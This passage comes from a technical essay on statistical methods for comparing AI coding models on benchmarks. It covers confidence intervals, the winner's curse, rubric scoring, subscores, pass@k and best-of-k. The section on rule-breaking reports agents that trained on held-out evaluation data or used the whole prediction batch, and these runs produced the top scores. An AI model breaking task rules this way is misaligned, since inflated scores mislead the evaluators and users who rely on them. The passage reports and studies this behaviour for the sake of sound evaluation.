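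This caution partly offsets the problem of multiple comparisons. When two independent scores have equally wide intervals that just avoid overlapping, the p-value for their difference is about 0.006. Comparing fourteen equally good models would then produce about 0.5 false alarms on average, instead of four or five. But this protection doesn't adjust to the number of models, and it misses real differences that paired tests with Holm's correction could find.

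### Tied models with different strengths

Astra (44.2 points), Claude Opus 5.5 (41.6) and GPT-6.1 Sol (41.2) effectively share second place on OWE-Bench. If the differences between them vary across tasks as much as the difference between Fable and Astra does, each gap has a 95 percent interval of nearly ±7 points. By the same estimate, Sonnet 5.5 could also belong to this group, since it is only 5.2 points behind Astra.

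The tied models ranked differently across sections. Cole and colleagues report that Opus came second in software engineering, Astra in physical engineering and scientific computing, and Sonnet in machine learning. Counting only the best of eight runs on each task puts Opus (58.4) just ahead of Astra (58.3).

ExpertCrowd-SWE has a similar tie for first place. Engineers wrote its 100 tasks for projects they know well, and the grading gives partial credit. Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models five times on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra 63.7, but the paired interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to 9.7 percentage points, with a Holm-corrected p-value of 0.20.

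Opus scored higher on 53 tasks, Astra on 41, and they tied on six. Their scores differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks; Opus led on eight of these and Astra on six. The correlation between their task scores was only 0.42. One model could therefore be clearly better for a team whose work resembles one group of these tasks, even though the overall scores don't show which model is better.

Lower in the ranking, paired comparisons separate some models whose own intervals overlap. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5 ± 3.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.0 ± 4.3, and the paired interval for Fable's lead is 1.6 to 10.5 points, which excludes zero. Paired comparisons also place Gemini ahead of Qwen 3.8 Max, but they don't separate Qwen, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.6. The rank intervals are therefore 1 to 2 for the two leaders, 3 for Fable, 4 for Gemini and 5 to 7 for the other three.

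Those paired intervals are not corrected for multiple comparisons, but Fable's lead over Gemini would probably still be significant after a correction. The seven models form 21 pairs, and 13 of those have gaps of 13 points or more. Once Holm's procedure has found those 13 gaps significant, the threshold for the next pair is 0.05/8, or about 0.006. The interval for Fable's lead implies a p-value of about 0.004, which is below that threshold.

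### Mean score or share of wins

The order can also depend on how a benchmark combines its tasks. Besides the mean, AutoLab reports *dominance*, the share of head-to-head contests that a model wins. Each task is one contest against each rival:

dominance = (wins + ½ × ties) / (number of tasks × number of rivals)

A model that beats every rival on every task has a dominance of 1, and the average over all models is always 0.5. Xu and colleagues calculated dominance for 11 models on 36 tasks, so each model had 360 contests, one against each of its 10 rivals on every task. Two of the models, mimo-v2.5-pro and glm-5, swap ranks depending on the measure.

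| Category | Tasks | Mean, mimo-v2.5-pro | Mean, glm-5 | Dominance, mimo-v2.5-pro | Dominance, glm-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics-chip programs | 4 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Model development | 7 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Puzzles | 10 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| System optimization | 15 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| All | 36 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

The mean depends on the size of each lead, so mimo's advantage of 0.15 on the ten puzzles outweighs glm's advantage of 0.05 on the 15 system-optimization tasks. Dominance counts how often a model beats its rivals, regardless of the margin. On the graphics-chip tasks, glm's mean is only 0.24, but its dominance is 0.75 because most rivals did even worse.

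Dominance is useful when a point means different things on different tasks. In AutoLab, matching the human reference solution earns 0.5 on tasks about speed but 1.0 on tasks with a bounded quality measure. A mean treats these points as equivalent, whereas dominance uses only the order of the models within each task. But dominance counts a lead of 0.001 as much as a lead of 0.5, so luck can decide many comparisons between models with similar scores. The 0.02 gap between the means of mimo and glm may itself be due to luck. Its standard error is about 0.03 if the difference between the two models varies across tasks as much as the difference between Fable and Astra does on OWE-Bench.

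Another drawback is that a model's dominance depends on which other models are in the table. In this invented example, C and D are two versions of the same model with identical scores.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean | Dominance, A and B only | Dominance, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 40 | 53 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 30 | 40 | – | 0.28 |
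| D | 60 | 30 | 30 | 40 | – | 0.28 |

When only A and B are compared, B beats A on two of three tasks. The added models lose every comparison with A but beat B on task 1, which moves A ahead of B even though neither has been run again. A company that enters many similar models could therefore change the dominance ranking of its competitors, but not their means.

### Why the leader is probably overrated

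A measured score is the true score plus luck, and good luck helps a model reach the top. The highest score in a noisy table is therefore too high on average, an effect known as the *winner's curse*. Suppose three models are equally good and each makes five runs, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 10. The highest of the three mean scores will exceed the true score by about 3.8 points on average. With 14 equally good models, the excess will be about 7.6 points. If one model is far ahead, it comes first with or without luck, and the effect nearly disappears.

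A fresh set of runs corrects the bias in the leader's score, because the new runs were not used to choose the leader. The evaluator has to report the average of the new runs alone, because combining five old runs with five new ones removes only half of the bias. To compare the leader with the models close behind it, the evaluator should rerun those models as well, since their first scores may also have been lucky.

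Rerunning the same tasks doesn't correct for a task set that happens to suit the leading model. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much this inflates the leader's score. They repeatedly drew new sets of tasks from a benchmark's existing ones, ranked the models again, and measured how far each winner's score on the drawn tasks exceeded its score on the full set. In a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified with 173 entries, the correction lowered the two tied leaders from 79.2 to 78.3 percent. The top score on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this 0.9-point correction.

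Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top-ranked model's score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The two largest corrections were on benchmarks with only 50 tasks. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues tested the correction by choosing a leader on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescoring it on the other half. The leader's original score was 2.38 points too high on average, and the correction reduced the error to 0.73 points. Halving the bias by adding tasks takes about four times as many tasks.

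## Scoring a draft section by section

In the constructed example, generation 2 scores 4 points higher than generation 1 because its core algorithm is better, even though its tests and documentation are worse. Section scores can reveal such changes, often with fewer runs than it takes to detect a difference in the total. But they also give the evaluator more chances to mistake luck for a real difference, and some add no information beyond the total.

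### How marks add up

The simplest method is to group a task's hidden tests by the part of the program they check. In the constructed example, the core algorithm is worth 40 points. If 200 tests cover it and a draft passes 130 of them, the draft earns 40 × 130/200, or 26 points. The number of tests is a poor measure of a section's importance. If only 10 tests cover the 15-point interface, each is worth 1.5 points, compared with 0.2 for a test of the core algorithm.

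A rubric uses written criteria instead of tests or alongside them, and large rubrics arrange the criteria in a tree. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, asked models to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. At the root of each paper's tree is the whole task. Each level below splits it into narrower requirements, down to "leaves" that a draft either passes or fails. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in all. An AI judge marks the leaves, and the marks then pass upward, level by level:

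score of a parent = Σ (child's weight × child's score) / Σ (children's weights)

A leaf's share of the total is therefore the product of the weight shares along the path from the root to that leaf. Suppose the root has two branches, "implement the method" with a weight of 3 and "run the experiments" with a weight of 1. If the first branch has two equal leaves, each is worth 3/4 × 1/2, or 37.5 percent of the total. If the second has 50 equal leaves, each is worth 0.5 percent. Counting all 52 leaves equally would give the experiments 96 percent of the marks instead of 25 percent.

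PaperBench has three types of leaf, which check whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, and whether its output matches the paper. The table gives the average score on each type for two models from 2024, based on three runs per paper, plus or minus one standard error.

| Model | Overall | Code looks correct | Code ran | Results match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 ± 0.8 | 35.4 ± 0.8 | 1.8 ± 0.7 | 0.7 ± 0.3 |
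| o1 | 13.2 ± 0.3 | 19.5 ± 1.2 | 5.7 ± 0.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

Sonnet wrote much more of the required code, but o1 seems to have got more of its code to run, which the overall scores don't show. A t-test on the difference in how much code ran gives a p-value of about 0.03, which is borderline after Holm's correction for three types of leaf.

### Gates and caps

With a plain weighted sum, good marks in one section can make up for a disastrous failure in another. Benchmark makers prevent this with a *gate*, a condition that sets the whole score to zero if the draft fails it. The blockers in FrontierCode, which Cognition released in June 2026, are gates. One of FrontierCode's unusual checks scores the tests that a model wrote by running them on the original, unrepaired code, where they have to fail. Other checks limit which files and how many lines a draft may change.

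A gate can give a zero for one small decision. In one task, Lu and colleagues asked models to route every warning in a C++ program through a new helper function. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The program prints the same text either way, but the code would break if someone later changed where the helper sends its output. A blocker requires the helper for the whole message, so this approach scores zero. Averaging over more runs wouldn't remove the zero, because it comes from the model's habit, not chance.

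A *cap* is milder. ExpertCrowd-SWE uses both, although Vrdoljak and colleagues use the word "blocker" for a condition that only caps the score:

- If the draft fails a gate, its score is 0.
- If it passes every gate but fails a blocker, its score is the weighted sum or the cap, whichever is smaller.
- Otherwise, its score is the weighted sum.

A cap of 0.60 lowers the score of a draft that would have earned 0.85 but doesn't affect one that would have earned 0.55, so caps lower strong models' scores more. Of the 3,495 runs, 274 lost marks to a cap and 80 failed a gate. Without these rules, Claude Opus 5.5 would gain 3.7 points and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1.1, but the ranking would stay the same. The effect on a single task can be much larger. In a task about canceling queued jobs, which Vrdoljak and colleagues give as the clearest example of a gate, Opus scored zero on all five runs and DeepSeek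 averaged 75.6 percent.

Partial credit still matters under such strict rules. Four of the seven models earned full marks on only 1 to 4 percent of their runs, so pass-or-fail scoring would have given them almost the same score. With partial credit, their scores range from 32 to 40 percent, which is enough to separate the best of them from the rest.

### Why sections rise and fall together

The noise in a total depends on the noise in each section and on how the sections vary together. If section i has a run-to-run standard deviation of σᵢ, and sections i and j have a correlation of rᵢⱼ across runs, their covariance is rᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ. The variance of the total is the sum of the section variances plus twice the covariance of every pair:

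variance of total = Σ σᵢ² + 2 Σ rᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ

In the constructed example, the standard deviations are 6 points for the core algorithm, 5 for the control logic, 3 for the interface and 2 for tests and documentation. Every pair of sections has a correlation of 1/7. The four variances add up to 36 + 25 + 9 + 4 = 74. Multiplying the standard deviations in each of the six pairs and adding the products gives 30 + 18 + 12 + 15 + 10 + 6 = 91, so the covariances contribute 2 × 91/7 = 26. The total variance is 100, which gives the standard deviation of 10 points used throughout the example.

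The standard deviation of the total would be 8.6 if the section scores were uncorrelated and 16 if they were perfectly correlated. Scores can also be negatively correlated, for example when a run spends most of its time on the algorithm and has little left for the documentation. The total then varies less than it would if the scores were uncorrelated.

A build failure has the opposite effect, because a program that doesn't compile fails the tests in every section. Suppose one in twenty runs of each generation fails to build and scores zero, while the other runs behave as before. For generation 1, the correlation between the core algorithm and the control logic rises from 0.14 to 0.54, and the standard deviation of the total rises from 10 to about 17. Comparing generations 1 and 2 would then take about 320 runs of each instead of 100.

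PaperBench has a similar weakness. A draft without the script that reruns its experiments gets zero on every leaf about running code or matching results. Those make up 94 percent of the leaves for one paper and 5 percent for another, so how much a missing script lowers the score depends heavily on the paper.

It helps to report the share of failed builds alongside the section scores of the drafts that did build, because those scores can mislead on their own. If a model's most ambitious drafts often fail to build, leaving them out may make the model look better or worse than it is.

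### Generation 1 against generation 2

The table applies the rule from the section on sample sizes, 16 σ² / gap², to each part of the example. The last column gives the p-value from a t-test if an evaluator makes 10 runs of each generation and the measured changes happen to equal the true ones.

| Section | True change | Standard deviation of one run | Runs of each generation needed | p with 10 runs each |
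|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core algorithm | +5 | 6 | 23 | 0.08 |
| Control logic | 0 | 5 | – | 1.00 |
| Interface | +1 | 3 | 144 | 0.47 |
| Tests and documentation | −2 | 2 | 16 | 0.04 |
| Total | +4 | 10 | 100 | 0.38 |

About 23 runs of each generation are enough to establish the improvement in the core algorithm, and about 16 are enough for the decline in tests and documentation. Establishing the change in the total takes 100, partly because the decline cancels some of the improvement. Without the decline, the total would rise by 6 points, and about 44 runs would be enough. That is still more than the 23 for the core algorithm, because the other sections add noise to the total.

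An evaluator who suspects in advance that generation 2 neglects tests in favor of the algorithm can do even better by subtracting one section's score from the other's. This difference changes by 7 points between generations and has a standard deviation of about 6, so about 12 runs of each generation are enough.

An evaluator who checks every section and reports the one that stands out may mistake random variation for a real change. With four sections, the chance that at least one would look significant is nearly one in five even if none had really changed. With 10 runs of each generation, the decline in tests and documentation has a p-value of about 0.04, which would be significant on its own, but correcting for four comparisons raises it to about 0.15. The decline is real in this example, but an evaluator couldn't tell that from these runs alone.

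An evaluator can plan for the correction with a manageable number of runs. The strictest of Holm's thresholds for four sections is 0.0125, which raises the factor in the rule from 16 to about 22. Detecting the decline then takes about 22 runs of each generation, and detecting the algorithm's improvement takes about 32, both far below 100. An evaluator who has already made the 10 runs can treat the decline as a hypothesis and test that one section on fresh runs, without correction.

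### When a section score adds information

Exam boards have long faced the same problem, because students and teachers want separate marks for each subject within a test. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed guidelines for when to report such marks. Under these guidelines, an algebra mark, for example, is worth reporting only if it predicts a student's true ability in algebra better than the mark for the whole test does.

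The answer depends on *reliability*, the share of the variation in a score that reflects true differences between test takers instead of luck. A section score adds value if

reliability of section > (correlation between true section score and true total)² × reliability of total

A section therefore has to be both reliable and distinct from the total. *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) applies the rule to a test for future teachers with 30 questions in each of four subjects. Only mathematics passed, with 0.85 on the left side and 0.76 on the right. Science failed, with 0.72 and 0.79. In a survey of 25 tests, 16 had no section that passed. As a rough guide, a section needs at least 20 questions and, after allowing for noise, a correlation below about 0.85 with the other sections.

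They also showed that differences between scores on short sections often don't repeat. They split the mathematics and science questions into three parallel forms, each with 10 questions per subject. On one form, 384 people did well in mathematics and poorly in science. On each of the other two, only 68 percent of them scored higher in mathematics than in science. Of the 373 people with the reverse pattern, only about half scored higher in science on another form.

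When we compare models, they take the place of the students, and luck comes from chance variation between runs. The next table applies the rule to the three generations in the constructed example, with 10 runs of each. Values in both columns range from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect).

| Section | Accuracy of the section's own score | Accuracy of a prediction from the total | Adds value? |
|---|---|---|---|
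| Core algorithm | 0.66 | 0.34 | Yes |
| Control logic | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Interface | 0.53 | 0.67 | No |
| Tests and documentation | 0.71 | 0.13 | Yes |

The tests and documentation section ties with the interface for the fewest points, but its score is the most informative of the four because it doesn't follow the total. The true interface score rises from 9 to 10 to 11, almost exactly in line with the total, so the total is a better guide to it than the interface's own noisy score.

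More runs do little to help the interface score catch up with the total, because they make the total more reliable too. The interface score would become the better guide only after about 1,000 runs of each generation. Haberman, Sinharay and Puhan (2006), in *Subscores for Institutions*, found something similar in two sets of real exam data, where section scores added little to the total even when averaged over all the students at an institution.

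These calculations use the true means, which a real evaluator has to estimate, and three models are far too few for that. Even with large samples, Haberman's rule doesn't account for the uncertainty in the estimates, as *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how to use standard statistical tests to check whether a section's advantage over the total could be due to chance.

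### Shrinking a noisy section score

An evaluator doesn't have to choose between the section score and the total. A weighted combination pulls the section score toward what the total predicts:

estimate = section average + a × (section score − section average) + b × (total − average total)

The weights a and b depend on how reliable the two scores are and how closely they are related. Sinharay and colleagues give the example of a fictional test taker who scores 12 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, but has a nearly average total. The estimated true score in mathematics is 13.1 based on the mathematics score alone, adjusted for its reliability, 18.3 based on the total alone, and 14.4 based on both. Puhan, Sinharay and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of Subscores Based on Classical Test Theory Methods*, found that such combined estimates were the most trustworthy of those they compared.

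In the constructed example with 10 runs, a is 0.16 for the interface and 0.68 for tests and documentation. Suppose generation 2 scores 12.5 on the interface, where the three generations average 10, and its total is close to average. The estimate keeps only 16 percent of the 2.5-point surplus, which gives about 10.4, compared with a true score of 10. If generation 2 scores 5 on tests and documentation, one point below average, the estimate is 5.3, because that score is more reliable and the total gives little information about it.

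Shrinking scores reduces errors on average, but it makes unusual models look more ordinary than they are. A model with a truly exceptional interface would lose most of its advantage in the estimate. Evaluators who publish shrunken scores should therefore publish the raw scores too.

### OWE-Bench's four domains

OWE-Bench reports scores for four domains. Each domain consists of separate tasks, so these are not section scores of one draft, but they raise the same question of which differences are real. Cole and colleagues give these means for the five highest-scoring models:

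| Domain | Tasks | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 8 | 62.2 | 44.3 | 49.7 | 43.1 | 42.2 |
| Physical engineering | 5 | 59.6 | 57.3 | 40.8 | 54.4 | 34.5 |
| Machine learning | 6 | 60.2 | 43.2 | 45.8 | 43.4 | 53.2 |
| Scientific computing | 7 | 37.4 | 35.7 | 29.3 | 27.5 | 26.4 |

Fable leads in every field, but the second-place model varies by field. The gap between two models has a 95 percent margin of error of about ±12 points in software, ±15 in physical engineering, ±14 in machine learning and ±13 in scientific computing. These margins assume that the gap between any two models varies across tasks as much as the gap between Fable and Astra, which has a standard deviation of about 17 points.

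Second place is uncertain in all four areas. The runner-up leads the third-placed model by 5.4 points in software, 2.9 in physical engineering, 7.4 in machine learning and 6.4 in scientific computing, all well within the margins of error. More runs of the same tasks would hardly help, and establishing the 5.4-point gap in software would take nearly 80 software tasks.

There is weak evidence that some models have different strengths. Astra leads Sonnet by 22.8 points in physical engineering but trails it by 10.0 in machine learning, a swing of about 33 points (±20). Tested alone, this swing has a p-value of about 0.004. But it is the largest of 36 possible swings among the four models that scored below Fable, and correcting for all of them raises the p-value to about 0.15. The swing is worth retesting on new tasks.

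Fable's lead over the runner-up is 12.5 points in software, 7.0 in machine learning and about 2 in each of the other domains. Only the software lead is as large as its margin of error, and it wouldn't remain significant after a correction for testing four domains. Fable's 17.9-point lead over Astra in software probably would. Fable's lead over Astra is much smaller in physical engineering and scientific computing, but this difference between domains may be due to chance. If the true lead were the same in all four domains, the measured leads would differ this much about 15 percent of the time.

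### Do rubric scores repeat?

The quality of a section score depends on its criteria. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, November 2026) tested rubrics written by a language model. For each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, an agent explored the project as it was before the fix and wrote typically about ten criteria, weighted from 1 to 3. A second model then read each proposed change, without running it, and decided which criteria the change met. The study covers 7,291 changes by 15 coding systems.

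Scores were consistent as long as the rubric stayed the same. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation was 2.0 points when the same change was judged again with the same rubric, and 8.1 points when a new rubric was written for the same task. Rankings of the changes within a task also varied much more between rubrics, with a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.75, compared with 0.96 between repeated judgments.

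The rubric scores mostly agreed with the tests. When one change passed a task's tests and another failed them, the passing change had the higher rubric score 83 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The scores of failed changes alone also separated the systems, although the tests mark all failures the same. Ranking the 15 systems by the average rubric score of their failed changes gave almost the same order as ranking them by the share of tasks they solved, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

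The criteria fell into four groups, and three of these predicted the test results about equally well, at 76 to 77 percent. The fourth, which covers collateral damage such as weakened tests or unnecessary changes to dependencies, was close to chance, at 58 percent. A change can leave the rest of the project intact without fixing the bug, so this group is still useful for measuring something the tests largely miss.

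Individual scores can still be badly wrong. One change scored 94 out of 100 even though a misplaced line stopped the program from loading. In another task, four systems made the same effective change and nothing else, but three scored 76 and the fourth scored 24. Agreement with tests shows that better changes tend to score higher, but it doesn't show that a 10-point gap means the same thing everywhere on the scale. The typical reference fix in these tasks changes seven lines, so the results may not carry over to programs that take hours to write.

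The 8-point variation between rubrics matters most for comparing models. A benchmark normally has one rubric per task, so that rubric's quirks affect the score of every run, and averaging over runs doesn't remove them. Benchmarks should score every model and generation with the same rubric. Where the ranking on a single task matters, averaging over several independently written rubrics would make it more trustworthy.

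## What an average hides

Section scores show where a draft is weak, but evaluators average them over runs too, and an average hides how much the runs differed. A model that scores 80 in four runs and 0 in a fifth has the same mean, 64, as a model that scores 64 every time.

Which model is better depends on whether the team checks each program before using it. A team that notices when a program doesn't work can discard it and run the model again, so it needs an average of 1.25 runs to get an 80-point program from the first model. A team that uses every program without checking it may prefer the second model, because one in five programs from the first is useless.

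### Plotting every run

The next table adds a third model with a mean of 64. All the scores are invented.

| Model | Five runs | Mean | Median | Lowest | Runs below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80, 80, 80, 80, 0 | 64 | 80 | 0 | 20% |
| B | 64, 64, 64, 64, 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 0% |
| C | 88, 76, 64, 52, 40 | 64 | 64 | 40 | 20% |

The median, or middle score, distinguishes only A from the other two, and the share of runs below 50 distinguishes only B. The lowest score is the only measure that separates all three, but it depends on a single run. A's scores are all far from the mean of 64, but its standard deviation of 36 points, compared with 19 for C, could also describe scores scattered widely around that mean.

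A plot with one dot per run shows all of this at once, and for five or ten runs it takes hardly more space than a mean with its interval. On a benchmark, each task needs its own row of dots. If all tasks share a row, differences in difficulty spread the dots out, and even a model that gets the same score on every run of a given task looks inconsistent.

A benchmark with dozens of tasks also needs summary figures, and most summary figures require more runs than the mean does. For bell-shaped scores, comparing medians takes up to 57 percent more runs than comparing means with the same precision. The median can also hide serious problems. Model A's median would still be 80 if two of its five runs had failed.

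A low percentile describes the bad runs directly. The 10th percentile is the score that one run in ten falls below, but five runs are too few to estimate it. All five have a 59 percent chance of scoring above it, and a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one run below it requires 29 runs.

The failure rate is easier to interpret, as long as the evaluator defines failure before seeing the scores, for example as a program that doesn't build or a total below 50. But it is just as hard to estimate from a few runs. If none of five runs fails, the 95 percent upper limit on the true failure rate is still 45 percent. Twenty runs without a failure lower that limit to 14 percent.

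Failures can also have different causes, which call for different remedies. Xu and colleagues read 302 AutoLab runs that had scored zero. Some models had stopped after barely exploring the problem, while others had used all their time without producing a valid program. More time might help the models that ran out, but it would not help those that stopped with time left.

### At least one success, or success every time

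Two measures summarize repeated pass-or-fail results. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If c of m runs at a task succeeded, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Suppose a model succeeds in 6 of 10 runs. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten. Four of these sets contain only failures, so pass@3, the estimated chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, is 1 − 4/120, or 0.97. Twenty contain only successes, so pass^3, the estimated chance that all three succeed, is 20/120, or 0.17. The model's maker could therefore advertise 97 percent and a critic could quote 17 percent from the same ten runs, although the success rate for a single attempt is 60 percent.

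The counting formulas give unbiased estimates of pass@k and pass^k, but they need at least k runs. Using the estimated pass rate of 0.6 directly gives 1 − 0.4³ = 0.94 for pass@3 and 0.6³ = 0.22 for pass^3. Because 0.6 is only an estimate, this shortcut makes pass@k too low and pass^k too high on average.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its tasks, and it can't be worked out from the overall pass rate. A model that always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass rate, pass@5 and pass^5 of 50 percent. A model that solves each task half the time also has a pass rate of 50 percent, but its pass@5 is 97 percent and its pass^5 is 3 percent.

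Bjarnason and colleagues calculated both measures from ten runs per task on SWE-bench Verified. The table shows two of their combinations, as percentages of tasks.

| Model and harness | One attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 | 52.9 | 15.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 | 76.2 | 49.1 |

DeepSWE-preview solves 15.5 percent of the tasks in all five attempts and fails 47.1 percent in all five. On the remaining 37.4 percent, the outcome of a single attempt depends on luck, compared with 27.1 percent for Devstral-2. If every task had the same 34.4 percent chance of success, DeepSWE-preview would solve 88 percent of them at least once in five attempts, but almost none all five times. It actually solves 52.9 percent at least once and 15.5 percent all five times, because it nearly always solves some tasks and nearly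 always fails others.

The higher figure is useful only to someone who can tell which of the five attempts succeeded. Pass^k is more useful to anyone who can't, especially if one unnoticed failure would do serious damage.

Graded scores need a pass mark before these formulas apply. Suppose a team can use only drafts that score at least 70. For the three generations of the constructed example, with bell-shaped scores and a standard deviation of 10 points, the chances are:

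| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 62 | 66 | 71 |
| One run reaches 70 | 21% | 34% | 54% |
| At least one of three does | 51% | 72% | 90% |
| All three do | 1% | 4% | 16% |

A 9-point improvement in the mean more than doubles the share of usable drafts. With a pass mark of 50, the same improvement would raise that share only from 88 to 98 percent. Evaluators therefore need to choose the pass mark in advance and for a practical reason. Otherwise, they can pick one that makes the improvement look larger or smaller.

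### Why the best of several runs rewards variability

For graded scores, the counterpart of pass@k is the *best of k*, the highest score among k runs. If scores follow a bell curve, then on average

best of k = mean + d × standard deviation

where d depends only on k. It is 0.56 for two runs, 0.85 for three, 1.16 for five and 1.42 for eight. A larger standard deviation raises the result directly, so this measure rewards inconsistency. The table compares an erratic model, with a mean of 62 and a standard deviation of 10, with a steady one, with a mean of 66 and a standard deviation of 3.

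| Runs | Erratic model, best | Steady model, best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 67.6 | 67.7 |
| 3 | 70.5 | 68.5 |
| 5 | 73.6 | 69.5 |
| 8 | 76.2 | 70.3 |

The steady model leads the erratic one by 4 points on a single run but trails it by 4 on the best of five. The steady model's worst run of five averages 62.5, compared with 50.4 for the erratic model.

AutoLab's results contain a similar reversal. Xu and colleagues report both the mean and the best of three runs, averaged over all tasks.

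| Model | Mean of three | Best of three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.1-pro | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| kimi-k2.6 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| grok-4-20 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.09 |

Gemini-3.1-pro has a higher mean score than kimi-k2.6 but a slightly lower best-of-three score. That 0.01 difference in best-of-three scores on 36 tasks could easily be luck, so the reversal is not firmly established. The effect of variability is clearer in the lower two models. Their means are almost equal, but gpt-5.4's best runs score 0.09 higher.

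Cole and colleagues found that scoring the seven strongest models on OWE-Bench by their best of eight runs, instead of the mean, adds 13.7 to 18.3 points. Gemini 4 Carbon gains the most, which narrows its gap behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 6.2 points to 1.7.

The best score out of k runs grows with k, so a best of three can't be compared with a best of eight. An evaluator with eight runs can get a comparable best of three by averaging the highest score over all 56 possible sets of three. The best of k is also noisier than the mean of the same runs. With five runs and bell-shaped scores, its standard error is about 50 percent larger, so comparing two models with the same precision takes more than twice as many runs.

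### Choosing the best draft

A user benefits from the best of k only by finding the best draft, usually with tests that don't match the real work exactly. If the test scores have a correlation of r with the drafts' true quality, and both are bell-shaped, the expected gain shrinks to

gain = r × d × standard deviation

If the correlation r is 0.5, keeping the best-looking of five drafts gives the erratic model an average of 67.8 points and the steady one 67.7, so the erratic model's 4-point lead shrinks to 0.1. Choosing by visible scores on OWE-Bench achieved only about half of the possible gain, which suggests that real correlations can be this low.

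Choosing among runs worked well in the flight-delay study. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated the effect of making three runs, rejecting any draft that breaks the task's rules and keeping the one that scores best on the data the agent could see. The median score on the hidden flights was 0.0081 higher than with a single run. That is about three quarters of a run-to-run standard deviation, and nearly as large as the gain from switching to the far more expensive GLM-5.3.

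### Rule-breaking at the top of the ranking

The rejection step in that procedure is essential because the highest-scoring draft may have broken the task's rules. Ten of the 312 runs in Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's second study broke the data rules, and the seven highest scores came from those ten. Five trained on labeled flights that the rules allowed only for evaluation. The other five calculated features from the whole batch of flights they were supposed to predict, so each prediction depended on the other flights in the batch. Without the ten runs, the best score fell from 0.8293 to 0.7695.

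None of the agents had seen the hidden flights, and the extra training data may really have improved the predictions. But teams usually have a reason for setting such rules. For example, a program that needs a whole batch of flights may not work when it has to predict one flight at a time.

Making more runs increases the danger. Someone who picked three of the 312 runs at random and kept the one with the highest score would end up with one of those seven drafts about 7 percent of the time. With ten runs, the chance rises to about 20 percent.

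Rule checks therefore have to come before ranking. Someone choosing a single draft can start at the top of the list and work down until one passes. Comparing models means checking every run, because breaking a rule can also raise a poor draft to an ordinary score. Three of the ten rule-breaking runs were not among the seven highest, so checking only the top scores would have missed them.

Evaluators also have to decide how to count rejected runs. If two of a model's ten runs break a rule and the other eight average 70, the model scores 70 when the evaluator excludes the rejected runs and 56 when they count as zero. The first score describes the quality of the runs that followed the rules, and the second is closer to what a user gets from one attempt. As with failed builds, publishing the share of rejected runs next to the score helps.

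### Visible and hidden tests

A draft that follows every rule can still work better on the tests the model could see than in actual use. On OWE-Bench, drafts scored an average of 18 points lower on hidden cases than on the ones provided, under the same scoring formula. Reporting only the visible scores would considerably overstate every model's ability.

The problem seems to get worse as programs grow. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) tested coding agents on 30 tasks, with reference solutions ranging from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating-system kernel. Each task has a written specification, visible tests that check features one at a time, and hidden tests that check features in combination. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while one hidden test may require all three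 in a single query. The specification already requires these combinations to work, so the hidden tests add no new requirements.

All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, so those scores could hardly distinguish them. Their scores on the hidden tests varied widely, and weaker models did worse. Zhao and colleagues subtract the hidden pass rate from the visible one and compare this gap with the size of the reference solution. Both the average gap and the largest gaps grew with size. The 90th percentile of the gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where a draft passed every visible test and no hidden ones.

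Task size explains only about a fifth of the variation. Some small tasks have features that interact in difficult ways, and some large ones divide into separate parts.

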